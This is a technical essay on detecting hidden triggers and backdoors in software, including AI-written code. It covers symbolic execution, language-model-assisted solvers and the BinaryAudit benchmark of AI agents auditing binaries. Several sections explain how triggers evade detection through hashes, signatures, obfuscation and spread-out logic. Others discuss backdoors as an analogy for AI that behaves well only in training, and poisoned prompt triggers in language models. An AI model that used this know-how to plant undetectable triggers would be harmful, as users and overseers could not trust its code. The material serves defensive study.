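In November 2025, *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) reported a case where the trigger dates were in the code. NuGet is the public package registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. An account called shanhai666 had published twelve packages in 2023 and 2024, nine of which contained sabotage code. Those nine worked as advertised, with a payload of about 20 lines among thousands of useful ones, and users had downloaded them 9,488 times. The registry has since removed them, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*.

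One package for SQL Server databases checks the date whenever a program runs a database command through it. After 8 August 2027, it draws a random number from 1 to 99 and immediately kills the program if the number is above 80. Three other database packages do the same after 29 November 2028. To the user, the program would seem to crash at random.

If the clock and the random number were both symbolic, an engine would need only one easy query to reach the payload. If the random number stayed concrete, each command would have about a one-in-five chance of reaching the payload, so ten commands would reach it about 88% of the time. However, none of the engines described earlier is built for .NET. Running the ordinary tests with the clock set to 2029 would have been simpler and would probably have exposed all four packages, because their payloads stay active once their date has passed. That test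 would miss a payload like NetSky's, which attacked during a single three-hour window.

Moving the clock to 2029 would also have hidden part of the sabotage in another of the packages, Sharp7Extend, which communicates with Siemens industrial controllers. This package kills programs at random from the day of installation until 6 June 2028, so that payload would already be off. A symbolic clock covers dates before and after the cutoff.

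Sharp7Extend has a second payload, which starts between 30 and 90 minutes after the program does. From then on, about four in five writes to the controller fail without an error message. An engine that used the same symbol for every clock reading would treat this payload as unreachable, for the reason given above. An engine that modelled the clock better would reach it, but the failed writes don't crash the program, so the tester would also have to read each value back from the controller to notice the failures.

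## Which programs and triggers defeat path exploration?

The date checks in the NuGet packages were plain comparisons with constants, so an engine that treated the clock as an input would have solved them easily. Other triggers are hard to find even when the engine tracks the relevant inputs. There may be too many paths to the check, the solver may not finish solving the formula, or the check may be a cryptographic one that only the attacker can satisfy. These obstacles need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

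### Too many paths

If 40 branches in a row depend on different parts of the input, the program has 2^40 paths, or about 1.1 trillion. An engine that explored a thousand paths a second would need about 35 years to finish. A loop that makes a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 bytes has 2^100 paths, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many for any computer to explore. Baldoni and colleagues give a worse case, a loop that reads a new number on every round and stops at the first one that isn't positive. It has infinitely many paths, one for each possible number of rounds.

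The mildest remedy is to choose which paths to explore first. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before backtracking, which saves memory but can get stuck in a loop. Breadth-first search extends all paths together, which finds varied behaviour sooner but takes far more memory. Other heuristics prefer paths close to code that no test has reached. The order determines which paths remain untried when time runs out, although it doesn't rule out any path in advance.

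A search order that works well for ordinary bugs may not suit backdoors. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark lines that might be vulnerable. Its version of KLEE then prioritises paths towards those lines and tries to leave any loop that contains none. It found 24% more distinct violations than EMPC, an earlier search method. But the prompt concentrates on memory errors and undefined behaviour, so the model could easily miss a backdoor line that sets a user's status to logged in.

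State merging reduces the number of paths. Suppose a program doubles y if x is below 5 and triples it otherwise. After this branch, the engine merges the two states into one, in which the new value of y is "2y if x < 5, otherwise 3y". If it does this after each of the 40 branches, it never carries more than two states at a time. *SseRex* (2026), a tool for programs on the Solana blockchain, merges states after the loop that reads in account data. With three yes-or-no fields in each of ten accounts, this avoids about a billion redundant states.

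Merging doesn't lose any paths, so a completed search is still a proof. But the formula now contains 40 either-or choices, and the solver has to sort through the combinations that the engine skipped. An engine can often trade path explosion for harder constraint solving, or the reverse, which may be why specialists disagree about the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues name path explosion, while the survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) names constraint solving.

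Most other remedies narrow the search:

| Remedy | What the engine does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Function summary | works out a function's effect once and reuses the formula at later calls | nothing if the summary covers every path; a partial or handwritten one can omit a trigger inside the function |
| Loop summary | uses one formula for any number of rounds | exact only for regular loops; nested loops are still a research problem |
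| Slicing | keeps only the code that affects a chosen operation | payloads that don't use that operation |
| Loop bound | stops after a fixed number of rounds | triggers that need more rounds |
| Precondition | assumes, for example, a known length or known opening bytes | triggers in inputs that break the assumption |

An engine that reuses results from paths that failed to reach a payload is more useful to a tester who wants to rule that payload out. Once the engine has fully explored the paths from a line and none reached the payload, it computes the conditions that made this impossible and attaches them to the line. It can then safely drop any later path that arrives there where the same conditions hold. According to Baldoni and colleagues, this cuts the number of paths exponentially in the best case. But somebody has to mark the payload in advance, and some loops keep the method from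 ever finishing.

### Conditions that a solver can't finish

The equation 3y + 7 = 100 was easy because multiplying by 3 takes a single addition. Multiplying two unknown 32-bit numbers, x and y, is much harder. Each bit of x determines whether to add a shifted copy of y, so the formula contains 528 products of two unknown bits. The solver has to try values for some bits, work out what follows, and backtrack when it finds a contradiction. In the worst case, each extra bit doubles the number of combinations to try. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes the formula only about four times as large but can make the search vastly longer.

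Division and remainder operations also slow down constraint solving. Brumley and colleagues found that they substantially increased solving time in MineSweeper, and Baldoni and colleagues describe another team that traced most of its early timeouts to these operations.

Concolic engines often avoid solving such arithmetic by fixing one of the unknowns at its value in the current run. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, a program fails if x equals the remainder of y² divided by 50 and x is also greater than y + 10. If the current run has y = 5, the engine calculates x = 25 and passes both checks. If it has y = 2, the engine gets x = 4, which is not greater than 12, but this rules out only y = 2.

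Floating-point arithmetic rounds at every step, and functions such as sine and cosine are hard to express as formulas. Bouras and Mechtaev give an example from the maths library FDLibM, where one branch requires the absolute value of x to be at least 2 and sin(x)·cos(x) to be negative. A version of KLEE built for floating-point code can't solve this condition. But x = 2 satisfies it, as do about half of all larger numbers, so a fuzzer would pass the check within a few tries. To resist both symbolic execution and fuzzing, a condition has to be hard to solve and true for very few inputs.

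Pointers that depend on the input are also hard to handle, because each one may refer to many addresses. If a program uses an input byte as an index into a 256-entry table, an engine that forks for each possible entry has 2^64 paths after eight lookups. The engine can instead write one formula with 256 cases per lookup, but a pointer that could refer to any address in memory would need far too many cases. The engine Mayhem therefore keeps a read address symbolic only if its possible values span a small range, for instance 1,024, and always picks a single value for each write address. It can miss a trigger that depends on an address it didn't pick.

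Linked data structures multiply the possibilities again. Bouras and Mechtaev wrote a function that processes a list only if its nodes form a ring with shortcuts in the right places, a shape that involves ten pointers. KLEE didn't get past the check in ten minutes. Their own engine, Gordian, got past it in two seconds after a language model suggested five plausible shapes for the list.

Strings are difficult partly because their length is unknown, and a loop over the characters can fork on each one. Some solvers can treat a whole string as a single value and solve constraints that involve joining or searching strings. But *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) lists strings among the limits of current solvers, along with floating-point and non-linear arithmetic.

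#### What a timeout means

A timeout does not show whether the branch is reachable. It is also not evidence of malice, because ordinary code often uses division and remainders.

If the engine continues past the undecided branch, as in King's approach, the formula sometimes becomes easier to solve because later conditions leave the solver fewer values to consider. The engine may also find a payload beyond the branch, but the tester would then have suspicious code without an input that runs it or proof that such an input exists.

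#### Deliberately scrambled code

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to analyse, and can make even trivial conditions slow to explore. Yadegari and Debray (2015), in *Symbolic Execution of Obfuscated Code*, measured this on a program with two nested checks and three paths. S2E explored the original in 18 seconds with seven queries. After a commercial obfuscator processed the program, a depth-first search ran for more than 12 hours and created nearly 15,000 states, but produced no new inputs. A random search order succeeded, but took almost four hours.

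The obfuscator had translated the program into instructions for a custom interpreter. S2E then explored the many things the interpreter could do with other instructions, most of them irrelevant to this program. Yadegari and Debray got much better results by tracking exactly which bits depend on the input. Their remedies address three kinds of obfuscation, and an attacker can invent other kinds.

### Conditions that nobody can reverse

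A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. Computing the value is quick, but for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from the value except by trying inputs. If a program compares the hash of its input with a stored value, finding an input that makes them match means inverting the hash.

Fuzzers do no better against hashed triggers. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) explains that a small change to the input produces a seemingly unrelated hash. Splitting the comparison into bytes, which worked well on plain constants, therefore fails. A fuzzer can match the first byte of the hash after about 256 tries, but its next change to the input scrambles that byte again.

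Solvers have made only limited progress against SHA-256, a widely used hash function with 64 steps. According to *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024), a researcher in 2016 used a solver to find two inputs with the same hash in a version reduced to 24 steps, but could not get past 24. Finding such a pair is easier than finding an input that opens a branch guarded by a hash check, because the researcher could choose both inputs.

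A hash can't protect a secret that is easy to guess. There are only 456,976 strings of four lower-case letters, so a tester could try them all in 46 seconds at 10,000 a second. A long random secret has too many possible values for this to work.

If a trigger checks a digital signature, there is no weak password to guess. The attacker signs a message with a private key, and the program contains only the public key that verifies the signature. A testing tool would have to forge a signature to reach the hidden branch. The xz backdoor of 2024 used this kind of check.

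The tester may still be able to examine the payload. *AutoTam* (2026), a tool for checking network protocols, replaces cryptographic functions with stand-ins that can return any value, so KLEE can explore the code behind them. The tester learns what the program would do if the check succeeded. An attacker can prevent this by encrypting the payload too, but the program then has to decrypt data and run it as code, which is unusual in ordinary software.

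### What theory rules out

No tool can find every hidden trigger in every program. Brumley and colleagues show this using the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Any program P can be given a payload that runs when P finishes. A tool that could always tell whether the payload runs could also tell whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. A tool might still work on all programs of some restricted kind.

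Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask which kinds of function allow backdoors to be detected. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only during training. They consider a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, and define a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
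2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. It is *efficiently defendable* if the strategy also runs in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough.

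The defender in this game already has the suspect input, so the task is easier than searching for it. A defender with a tool that could reliably find x\* inside f\* would win by comparing the tool's result with that input. If defenders cannot win the game for some class of functions, then no tool can reliably find x\* for that class.

The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game, since someone who plants a backdoor can choose the password. But if the attacker could choose x\*, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them honest, and the defender would have no way to decide between them. In practice, a tester may have a specification that shows which one is honest.

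#### Unlimited computing time

With no limit on computing time, the defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension* of the class, and otherwise can't. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

For programs of up to one megabyte, the VC dimension is at most 8 million, because 8 million bits can describe at most 2^8,000,000 different programs. A trigger that is a single 8-byte value has ε = 2^-64. Multiplying the two gives about 4 × 10^-13, so, ignoring a constant factor, the defender would almost never lose.

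The defender's winning strategy resembles comparing the suspect function with a second program. The defender takes a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, fits a new function from the class to them, and runs the new function on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. The samples almost never include the trigger, so the new functions don't reproduce the backdoor. But the general fitting method takes exponential time.

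#### Realistic computing time

A class of functions is efficiently defendable if an algorithm can learn it from random examples in polynomial time. Defending is sometimes much faster than learning, as with decision trees, which test one input bit after another until they reach an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the tests a suspect input goes through. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more tests, so an input that does is probably a trigger.

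Circuits of polynomial size can represent almost any practical computation on inputs of fixed length. They are not efficiently defendable under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally large circuits that do the same thing. Under these assumptions, the attacker can change a function's answer on one input, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing at random.

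Backdoors that rely on this kind of obfuscation are a weaker threat to ordinary code than they sound. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as far from practical. In the proof by Christiano and colleagues, the honest function is also obfuscated, so the backdoor is undetectable among obfuscated programs, and a customer could avoid it by refusing all such programs.

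Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers prompt triggers planted by attackers who can tamper with a language model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. For the backdoor to work, training has to teach the model the trigger rule. A defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples could therefore learn the rule in the same way. This argument doesn't apply to a trigger in a program, because the program's author writes the condition directly. For example, a language model can insert a call to a hash function without having learned to compute hashes.

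### Branches that stay shut as a warning sign

If no test has reached one side of a branch and no solver has ruled that side out, the engine can still report the branch to the tester, along with the unsolved formula. Brumley and colleagues consider such formulas useful to malware analysts because they summarise what would have to be true for the hidden code to run.

Someone who receives code from a language model can also refuse it and ask for another version. If the code contains a hash, they can decide whether the code needs it without inverting it. For example, a function that computes the price of an order doesn't need a hash.

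This is much harder to apply to programs that do need cryptography. A login page normally compares the hash of a password with a stored value, and a backdoored page might add a second comparison of the same kind. A solver has equal trouble reaching either branch. The difference is that one stored value comes from the owner's account database and the other is fixed in the code. A software updater is even less clear-cut, because it installs whatever the holder of the vendor's key has signed. That gives the vendor as much power as many backdoors would, and it is legitimate only because the owner agreed to it.

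A workable rule might allow cryptography only through a standard library, only where the specification calls for it, and only with keys and stored hashes that have a known owner. The engine could then replace the library with stand-ins and explore both sides of each check. This rule would work well for a price calculator but poorly for a cryptographic library. Timeouts on harmless arithmetic would also add entries to the list, and reviewers who see dozens of false alarms may stop reading it carefully.

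Attackers can also avoid opaque code altogether. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which the trigger is spread over ordinary-looking logic. With four yes-or-no inputs it looks like this:

```c
int honest(int a, int b, int c, int d) {
    return c && d;
}

int altered(int a, int b, int c, int d) {
    int t = a || (d && b);
    t = (t && b) || (d && c);
    return t && c;
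}
```

The functions differ only when a, b and c are true and d is false. The same pattern extends to more inputs: with 65, only one of the 2^65 combinations gives the wrong answer. Yet on random inputs, each of the four possible input combinations for any "and" or "or" has at least a 1 in 8 chance of occurring. About a hundred random tests would very probably cover all four combinations for every operator, leaving no untested branch to report.

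A solver can easily handle this example if the tester has the honest function for comparison. The two functions give different answers only when c is true and d is false, and those values force all the others. Without the honest function, the tester could try rewriting the formula. Multiplying it out gives "a and b and c, or c and d", which makes the part that is almost never true easy to see. But this works only if the tester finds a suitable rewrite, and Christiano and colleagues offer rewriting only as a direction for research.

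### Would simpler code help?

Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that testing AI-written code afterwards will keep missing rare paths, because tests that find nothing have often not reached the relevant code. The paper proposes enforcing hard security rules while the model writes the code, such as checking the bounds of every array access. These rules would prevent many ordinary vulnerabilities but not a backdoor opened by a secret password.

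A rule against hidden triggers could require that a symbolic engine explore every path in every function within a set time and leave no formula unsolved. Cryptography would have to stay in an approved library. An attacker could still write a comparison with an 8-byte constant, but the engine would find the matching input with one solver query. Code containing a condition that the solver couldn't handle would fail the rule, whatever the condition's purpose.

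Some evidence suggests that code can be made easier to analyse without changing its purpose. *Symbolon* (2026) rewrites programs to suit symbolic execution, for example by replacing floating-point decisions with integer ones. One of its rewrites, which moves non-linear terms out of branch conditions, raised coverage by 54%. For a backdoor search, the simplified version should be the one that ships, because simplification may have removed a trigger that is still in the original.

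Parsers, compressors and video decoders can't easily meet such a rule because they have to loop over long inputs. The tester would have to accept a bound on the number of iterations or ask for a proof that covers all of them. Even simple code needs a test oracle. The engine would list a path taken when the user name is "qz81", but a person or an automated check would still have to flag it. A person can realistically read through all the paths in a function that has 40 of them.

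It isn't clear how simple code must be for hidden triggers to be detectable. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, which correspond to logical formulas of moderate size, are efficiently defendable. Read's example shows that short, loop-free code can hide a trigger from a reader. A limit on length or nesting would therefore be a poor substitute for running the engine on each function and checking that it finishes.

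## What do language models add to the search?

A solver treats a sine, a linked list and a JavaScript file alike, as bits that must satisfy a formula. It can't use what a programmer knows about them, for example that a JavaScript statement starting with "re" probably continues as "return". Language models learn much of this from the code and manuals in their training data. Researchers have tried using models to replace the solver, to help it, and to check the code for backdoors. Models also give wrong answers, so much depends on how a tool uses their output.

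### In place of the solver

The most direct experiment is to have a model produce everything a symbolic engine would. Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80 small C programs and KLEE's output for each, then tested it on 20 more. The model predicted the right number of paths for four of the 20. For one 15-line program, KLEE found 1,002 paths and the model predicted 12. GPT-4o is now an old model, and later tools give the model less to do at once.

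AutoBug, a tool by Li and colleagues, gives the model one path at a time. The prompt contains the property to check and the program's own code, cut down to the part that matters on that path, and the model answers PASS or FAIL. Because AutoBug doesn't translate the path into a formula, it doesn't need a solver that can handle strings or floating-point numbers. The shorter prompts also suit models small enough to run on an ordinary PC.

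A PASS from a model is much weaker evidence than an "unsatisfiable" from a solver. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues asked 14 models questions about 500 C programs, such as whether a number can overflow or whether a run can reach a certain line. Most of the models reliably confirmed properties that held, but their ability to detect violations varied widely and fell sharply as the programs got longer. A backdoor search needs the opposite strength, because it has to find violations in long programs.

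#### Filling in the rest of the file

Cottontail, the tool that Tu and colleagues built on SymCC, keeps the path conditions and asks a model (GPT-4o-mini in their tests) to solve them. The prompt contains the condition and an existing input with two gaps, one for the byte that the condition restricts and one, of any length, for the rest of the input. Where an ordinary solver turned "return" into "r9turn", the model filled the first gap with "e", which also satisfies the condition, and the second with "turn y;}".

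Cottontail then evaluates the path condition on the model's answer. If the condition doesn't hold, Cottontail replaces the answer with a value from a traditional solver, so a wrong answer leaves the tester no worse off than with SymCC. It has no such safeguard for syntax. The example Tu and colleagues print is missing a closing bracket, so a JavaScript parser would reject it.

The model still does far better than the solver on average. The share of inputs that the parser accepted rose from 0.1% to 22.7% for a JavaScript library and from 12.5% to 43.8% for a JSON library. The paper calls this a more than hundredfold improvement, but only the JavaScript figures support that. Cottontail covered 49,535 lines in 12 hours on eight libraries, 16.5% more than SymCC's 42,524. The paper gives 14.15% because it divides by the larger total. Cottontail also found six new memory errors. Because its inputs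 can grow, it can also reach triggers that need a longer message than the seed.

#### Path conditions in plain English

ConcoLLMic hands over much more of the work. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Agentic Concolic Execution*, describe a version of the concolic loop in which a model carries out most of the steps:

1. A model adds logging statements to the source code, so that each run leaves a record of the blocks it executed. This works in any language the model can write.
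2. After a run, an agent (a model that can use tools) reads the executed files with the unexecuted blocks cut out. It chooses a branch to reverse and writes down what an input must satisfy to get there, as a formula, as code or in English.
3. A second agent looks for such an input. It can write and run Python, and it can call Z3, a widely used SMT solver.
4. ConcoLLMic runs the program on the result. It keeps the input if the run reaches the intended lines or any other new code.

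One test program counts the floating-point numbers between its two arguments and fails if there are 20 or fewer. The starting input, 1.00 and 1.00001, has 84 between them, so a conventional engine records 84 rounds of a loop that converts numbers to raw bits and back. The first agent wrote one English sentence asking for two numbers with at most 20 floating-point numbers between them. The second agent used a few lines of Python to step up from 1.0 and returned 1.000002384185791. KLEE can find this bug only with a special floating-point version, which its developers spent more than ten months building.

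The agents can also change the program's environment, which is harder for most engines. The calculator bc has a branch that runs only when memory allocation fails. ConcoLLMic wrote a small library to replace the standard memory-allocation function, made every request from the 30th onwards fail, and ran bc with it. The same method could supply a false date or machine name without anyone first writing an environment model, but only if the agent identified the date or name as something to change.

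Luo and colleagues tested ConcoLLMic on eight C and C++ programs for up to 48 hours each. On average, it covered 233% more branches than KLEE, 130% more than SymCC and 81% more than the fuzzer AFL++. It found 11 new bugs across these programs and four other programs that mix languages. The other tools in the comparison all missed six of those bugs. Each test input took 69 seconds and cost 21 cents to produce, for a total of $20 to $94 per program. SymCC produces inputs about 800 times as fast, so ConcoLLMic gets its coverage from well-chosen inputs.

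The model's wrong answers mostly waste time. In a sample of 50 failed attempts on an audio converter, the first agent had written a wrong or incomplete condition in 24%, and the second agent's input had contradicted the condition in 6%. In 36%, no input could have reached the chosen branch in that build of the program. ConcoLLMic discards an input that reaches neither its target nor any code that earlier inputs missed. But it relies on logging code that the model inserted, and an ordinary coverage tool confirmed only 84% of the cases in which the log showed an input reaching its target lines. A tester who finds an input that appears to trigger a backdoor should therefore confirm it on an unmodified copy of the program.

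A search that finds nothing has no such check. Luo and colleagues state that concolic execution based on language models can't be used to verify programs.

### As a helper for the solver

Gordian, by Bouras and Mechtaev, still uses KLEE and its solver for the search. It first runs KLEE briefly, with the solver's time limits cut by 90%, to find branches that KLEE fails to enter. For each one, it gives a language model the surrounding code and asks for a short piece of helper code, which the paper calls ghost code. The model can invert a difficult fragment, replace it with a simpler one, or propose shapes for a data structure.

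This program, adapted from one of their examples, shows how inversion works:

```c
int b = (a*a + 6) % 97;
if (b == 42 && a > 20)
    payload();
```

The difficult fragment is the first line, which takes the remainder of a square. Gordian replaces b with a free symbol β, so the solver only has to handle β = 42 and a > 20. The language model writes a function that works backwards from b. The function tries every a from 0 to 96 and returns the values that give 42, which are 6 and 91. Only 91 is greater than 20, so Gordian runs the original program on 91, and the payload runs.

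The helper's list is incomplete because remainders repeat. If the program required a > 100, neither 6 nor 91 would work, but 103 would. Gordian might then abandon a branch that a real input can reach.

The solver sometimes gives the helper values that no input can produce. One branch in the maths library FDLibM needs sin(x)·cos(x) to be negative. The solver has no information about how sine behaves, so it proposes a sine of 10 and a cosine of −1. The inverse function returns the closest real angle, about 1.67. An earlier check requires the absolute value of x to be at least 2, so Gordian moves to the nearest permitted value, 2.0, and computes forwards again. This gives a sine of 0.909 and a cosine of −0.416, whose product is negative, so the branch condition is met. Gordian repeats these backward and forward steps until the two halves of the path agree or it runs out of time.

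Some fragments can't be inverted because they discard information or depend on something outside the program. For these, the model writes a simplified stand-in that the solver can handle. The model is also prompted to write stand-ins for cryptographic functions, but these don't reveal the input that activates a trigger protected by a hash, because the solver would find an input that satisfies the stand-in and the original program would reject it.

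For data structures, the model proposes a few plausible shapes, such as a chain, a broken ring and a complete ring. Gordian fixes the pointers that make up each shape and leaves the stored values symbolic. This got it past the ten-pointer check that stopped KLEE. If the trigger depends on a shape the model didn't propose, Gordian can miss it.

The helper code is often wrong. Of the 100 inversion attempts that Bouras and Mechtaev examined, 45 led to an input that took the branch. In 37, the code was defective: it didn't run, returned its results in an unusable form, or wasn't an inverse at all. The other 18 looked reasonable but never converged on an answer. A 45% success rate is good enough here because Gordian runs every input on the original program, which exposes the failures. But if Gordian returns "unsatisfiable" after using an approximate inverse, that doesn't prove that the path is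 infeasible.

#### Small programs and large ones

LogicBombs is a set of 53 C programs that average about 21 lines. Each has one hidden branch and isolates one obstacle, such as floating-point arithmetic or a pointer that depends on the input. Bouras and Mechtaev ran three versions of KLEE on it, and ran Gordian and ConcoLLMic with three language models each. They also measured how many lines the tools reached in FDLibM and in four programs that process structured input: an XML library, a YAML library, the JSON tool jq and the calculator bc. The ranges below span the KLEE versions or the language models, for runs of up to 36 hours.

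| Test | KLEE | ConcoLLMic | Cottontail | Gordian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicBombs, hidden branches opened (of 53) | 17–21 | 33–35 | not tested | 45–50 |
| FDLibM, lines covered | 57–70% | 29–31% | not tested | 83–90% |
| Four structured-input programs, lines covered | 13–26% | 7–8% | 27–32% | 48–56% |

LogicBombs is the closest of these tests to a backdoor search, because a tool gets credit only for reaching the hidden branch. With its best model, Gordian reached 50 branches, including every one that KLEE or ConcoLLMic reached and nine that neither did. But LogicBombs is older than the models, so they may have been trained on its programs, and its obstacles were not designed to resist a language model.

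ConcoLLMic does much better than KLEE on the small programs and much worse on the larger ones. The obvious explanation is that a model can reason about one difficult condition but cannot keep track of many at once. Bouras and Mechtaev argue this for FDLibM, where an input has to satisfy a long chain of floating-point checks. A solver, by contrast, keeps every earlier condition in its formula.

This doesn't explain why Luo and colleagues got the opposite result on real programs. Both teams tested bc and libyaml, and both found that ConcoLLMic outperformed KLEE on libyaml. On bc, Luo's team found that ConcoLLMic did much better than KLEE, while Bouras and Mechtaev measured line coverage of about 5–7% for ConcoLLMic and up to 45% for KLEE. Both teams used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. Luo's team is also unlikely to have run KLEE badly, since one of its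 members, Cristian Cadar, helped create KLEE.

The step that adds logging is a more likely cause. Bouras and Mechtaev report that it often failed on their programs, because some functions were too long for the model to reproduce and others had no safe place for a logging statement. The affected files counted as zero coverage. Luo and colleagues describe splitting long files into chunks of up to 800 lines, and they successfully processed files of almost 4,000 lines. The two teams also measured coverage differently. Luo's team counted branches across each whole program, while Bouras and Mechtaev averaged line coverage over 19 chosen source files, so a few failed files could greatly lower the average.

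KLEE's poor results in the ConcoLLMic paper are also partly due to the choice of programs. One receives its input over a network, which KLEE doesn't support, and another is in C++, which it supports only partly. These are fair tests of a tool meant to work anywhere, but they provide little evidence of how well a model replaces a solver.

Each tool performed best in its own team's paper, so an independent comparison would help. For a backdoor search, the files left without logging matter more than the averages. A tester using ConcoLLMic should check which files these are, because the tool has no record of which code ran in them.

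### Ranking paths by suspicion

A model can also help choose which path to explore next. *CogniCrypt* (Edward and Eslamimehr, 2026) applies this to malware. The tool explores a program with angr, and a language model rates each waiting path from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to lead to malicious behaviour. The engine explores the highest-rated path first. A separate, smaller neural network then uses the path condition, the system calls and other features of the run to classify the path as malicious or not.

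In one example, ransomware written by GPT-4 checked for signs of an analyst's sandbox and for a disk larger than 50 gigabytes before it did any damage. The engine found 847 paths, and the model ranked the one with the payload third. Across the experiments, searching in the model's order reached 95% of the malicious code after 1,860 paths on average, compared with 6,950 for depth-first search.

The paper goes beyond saving time and offers "provable guarantees", in two theorems:

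- The soundness theorem states that if CogniCrypt reports a program as malicious, then the program really has a malicious path. The solver establishes that the path can run. That the path is malicious rests on the neural network, and the proof simply assumes that the network is right, except for its measured error rate.
- The completeness theorem states that CogniCrypt will detect a malicious path if the language model ranks it high enough for the engine to reach it within its budget. It also assumes that the neural network then recognises the path.

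The theorems show that the tool is right when its two models are right. They don't guarantee that it will catch a payload an attacker has written to look harmless. The introduction describes soundness as "no false negatives", but the soundness theorem is about false positives.

Another problem is that the proof relies on training that penalises false alarms five times as heavily as missed malware. The code that Edward and Eslamimehr print instead applies the factor of five to the malicious examples. In PyTorch, the library they use, this penalises missed malware more heavily and encourages false alarms.

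Edward and Eslamimehr's main result is 97.5% accuracy on malware written by language models. They list 2,500 malicious samples in this test set and no harmless ones, so a tool that called everything malicious would score 100%. The paper also reports 98.2% precision, which means that some alarms were false. That is impossible if every sample is malicious, so either the test included harmless programs that the paper doesn't list, or the figure is wrong. The accuracy therefore can't show how the tool would do on a normal mix of software.

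Even a reliable ranking of this kind would work better for malware than for backdoors. Ransomware has to encrypt files at some point, and a model has plenty of examples of that. But the payload in the backdoored sudo does only what a legitimate login also does.

### Reading the program for backdoors

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled programs. They planted backdoors in open-source server software, including the web server lighttpd, the network server dnsmasq, the remote-login server Dropbear and a load balancer called Sōzu. The agents had no source code, only the compiled files and tools such as Ghidra, which turns machine code back into something like C. In most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

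Grabowski and colleagues designed the backdoors in their benchmark, BinaryAudit, so that a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37%. Stronger models have come out since, and the team expected later models to improve quickly.

In one of the successes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a doctored copy of lighttpd that ran any command sent in an undocumented web header called X-Forwarded-Debug. It first searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the outside functions that each library uses, and found one library that calls popen, which runs shell commands. It traced the call to the function that reads the header, decompiled that function, and checked that the server used it. The search took less than five minutes. The model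 didn't need to solve for the trigger, because the trigger was the header's name, which appeared in the code.

#### The backdoor that looked normal

The team added seven lines of C to dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses to devices. If a device's request contains option 224, a number the team made up, the server passes the option's contents to the Unix shell as a command. Anyone on the network who can send such a request can therefore run commands on the server.

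Claude Opus 4.6 found the shell's name in the file early on, traced it to the right function and identified the call that runs the command. It then concluded that the call was probably dnsmasq's normal feature for running a script when it assigns an address. It moved on to other functions and did not return to that one.

The explanation was plausible because the feature is real, but the agent never checked where the command came from. The server's owner chooses the script that the real feature runs, whereas the backdoor takes its command from a stranger's packet. Knowing a lot about dnsmasq made the mistake easier to make, because the innocent explanation came from that knowledge.

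#### Alarms on clean programs

The models also reported backdoors in 28% of the benchmark's programs that had none. This figure is for the models generally, not the best one. If a tool with this false-alarm rate and Opus 4.6's detection rate screened 1,000 programs, one of which had a backdoor, it would raise about 280 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of flagging the real backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues would want a practical malware detector to have a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

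Some of the false alarms described behavior that the code did not have. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server would run any command passed to it in the option max-cache-ttl, which sets a time limit, and gave the example "--max-cache-ttl=/bin/sh". The source code reads the option as a number and never executes it.

### Dividing the work

Running the server once with that option would have refuted Gemini's claim in seconds. The claim was false, but it was specific enough to test, which makes it much more useful than a general warning about suspicious code. A tester can require every report to include an input or setting that should trigger the payload, then run the program with it. Ruling out invented backdoors this way takes almost no human time. However, a tester might discard a real backdoor because the model got one detail of the trigger wrong, so if a report on a suspicious function fails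 the test, it is better to pass it to a concolic engine than to drop it.

The dnsmasq case needs the same combination in a different order. The agent had located the dangerous call, and the remaining question was whether a packet can control the command. A symbolic engine can check this directly if the tester makes the packet's bytes symbolic and looks at whether the command depends on them. If it does, the solver can supply a packet that runs a harmless command of the tester's choice. Someone must still decide whether this is a backdoor, because running the input shows only that the branch can be reached and what happens next. Here a one-line rule is enough, since no version of dnsmasq should take shell commands from a device that is asking for an address.

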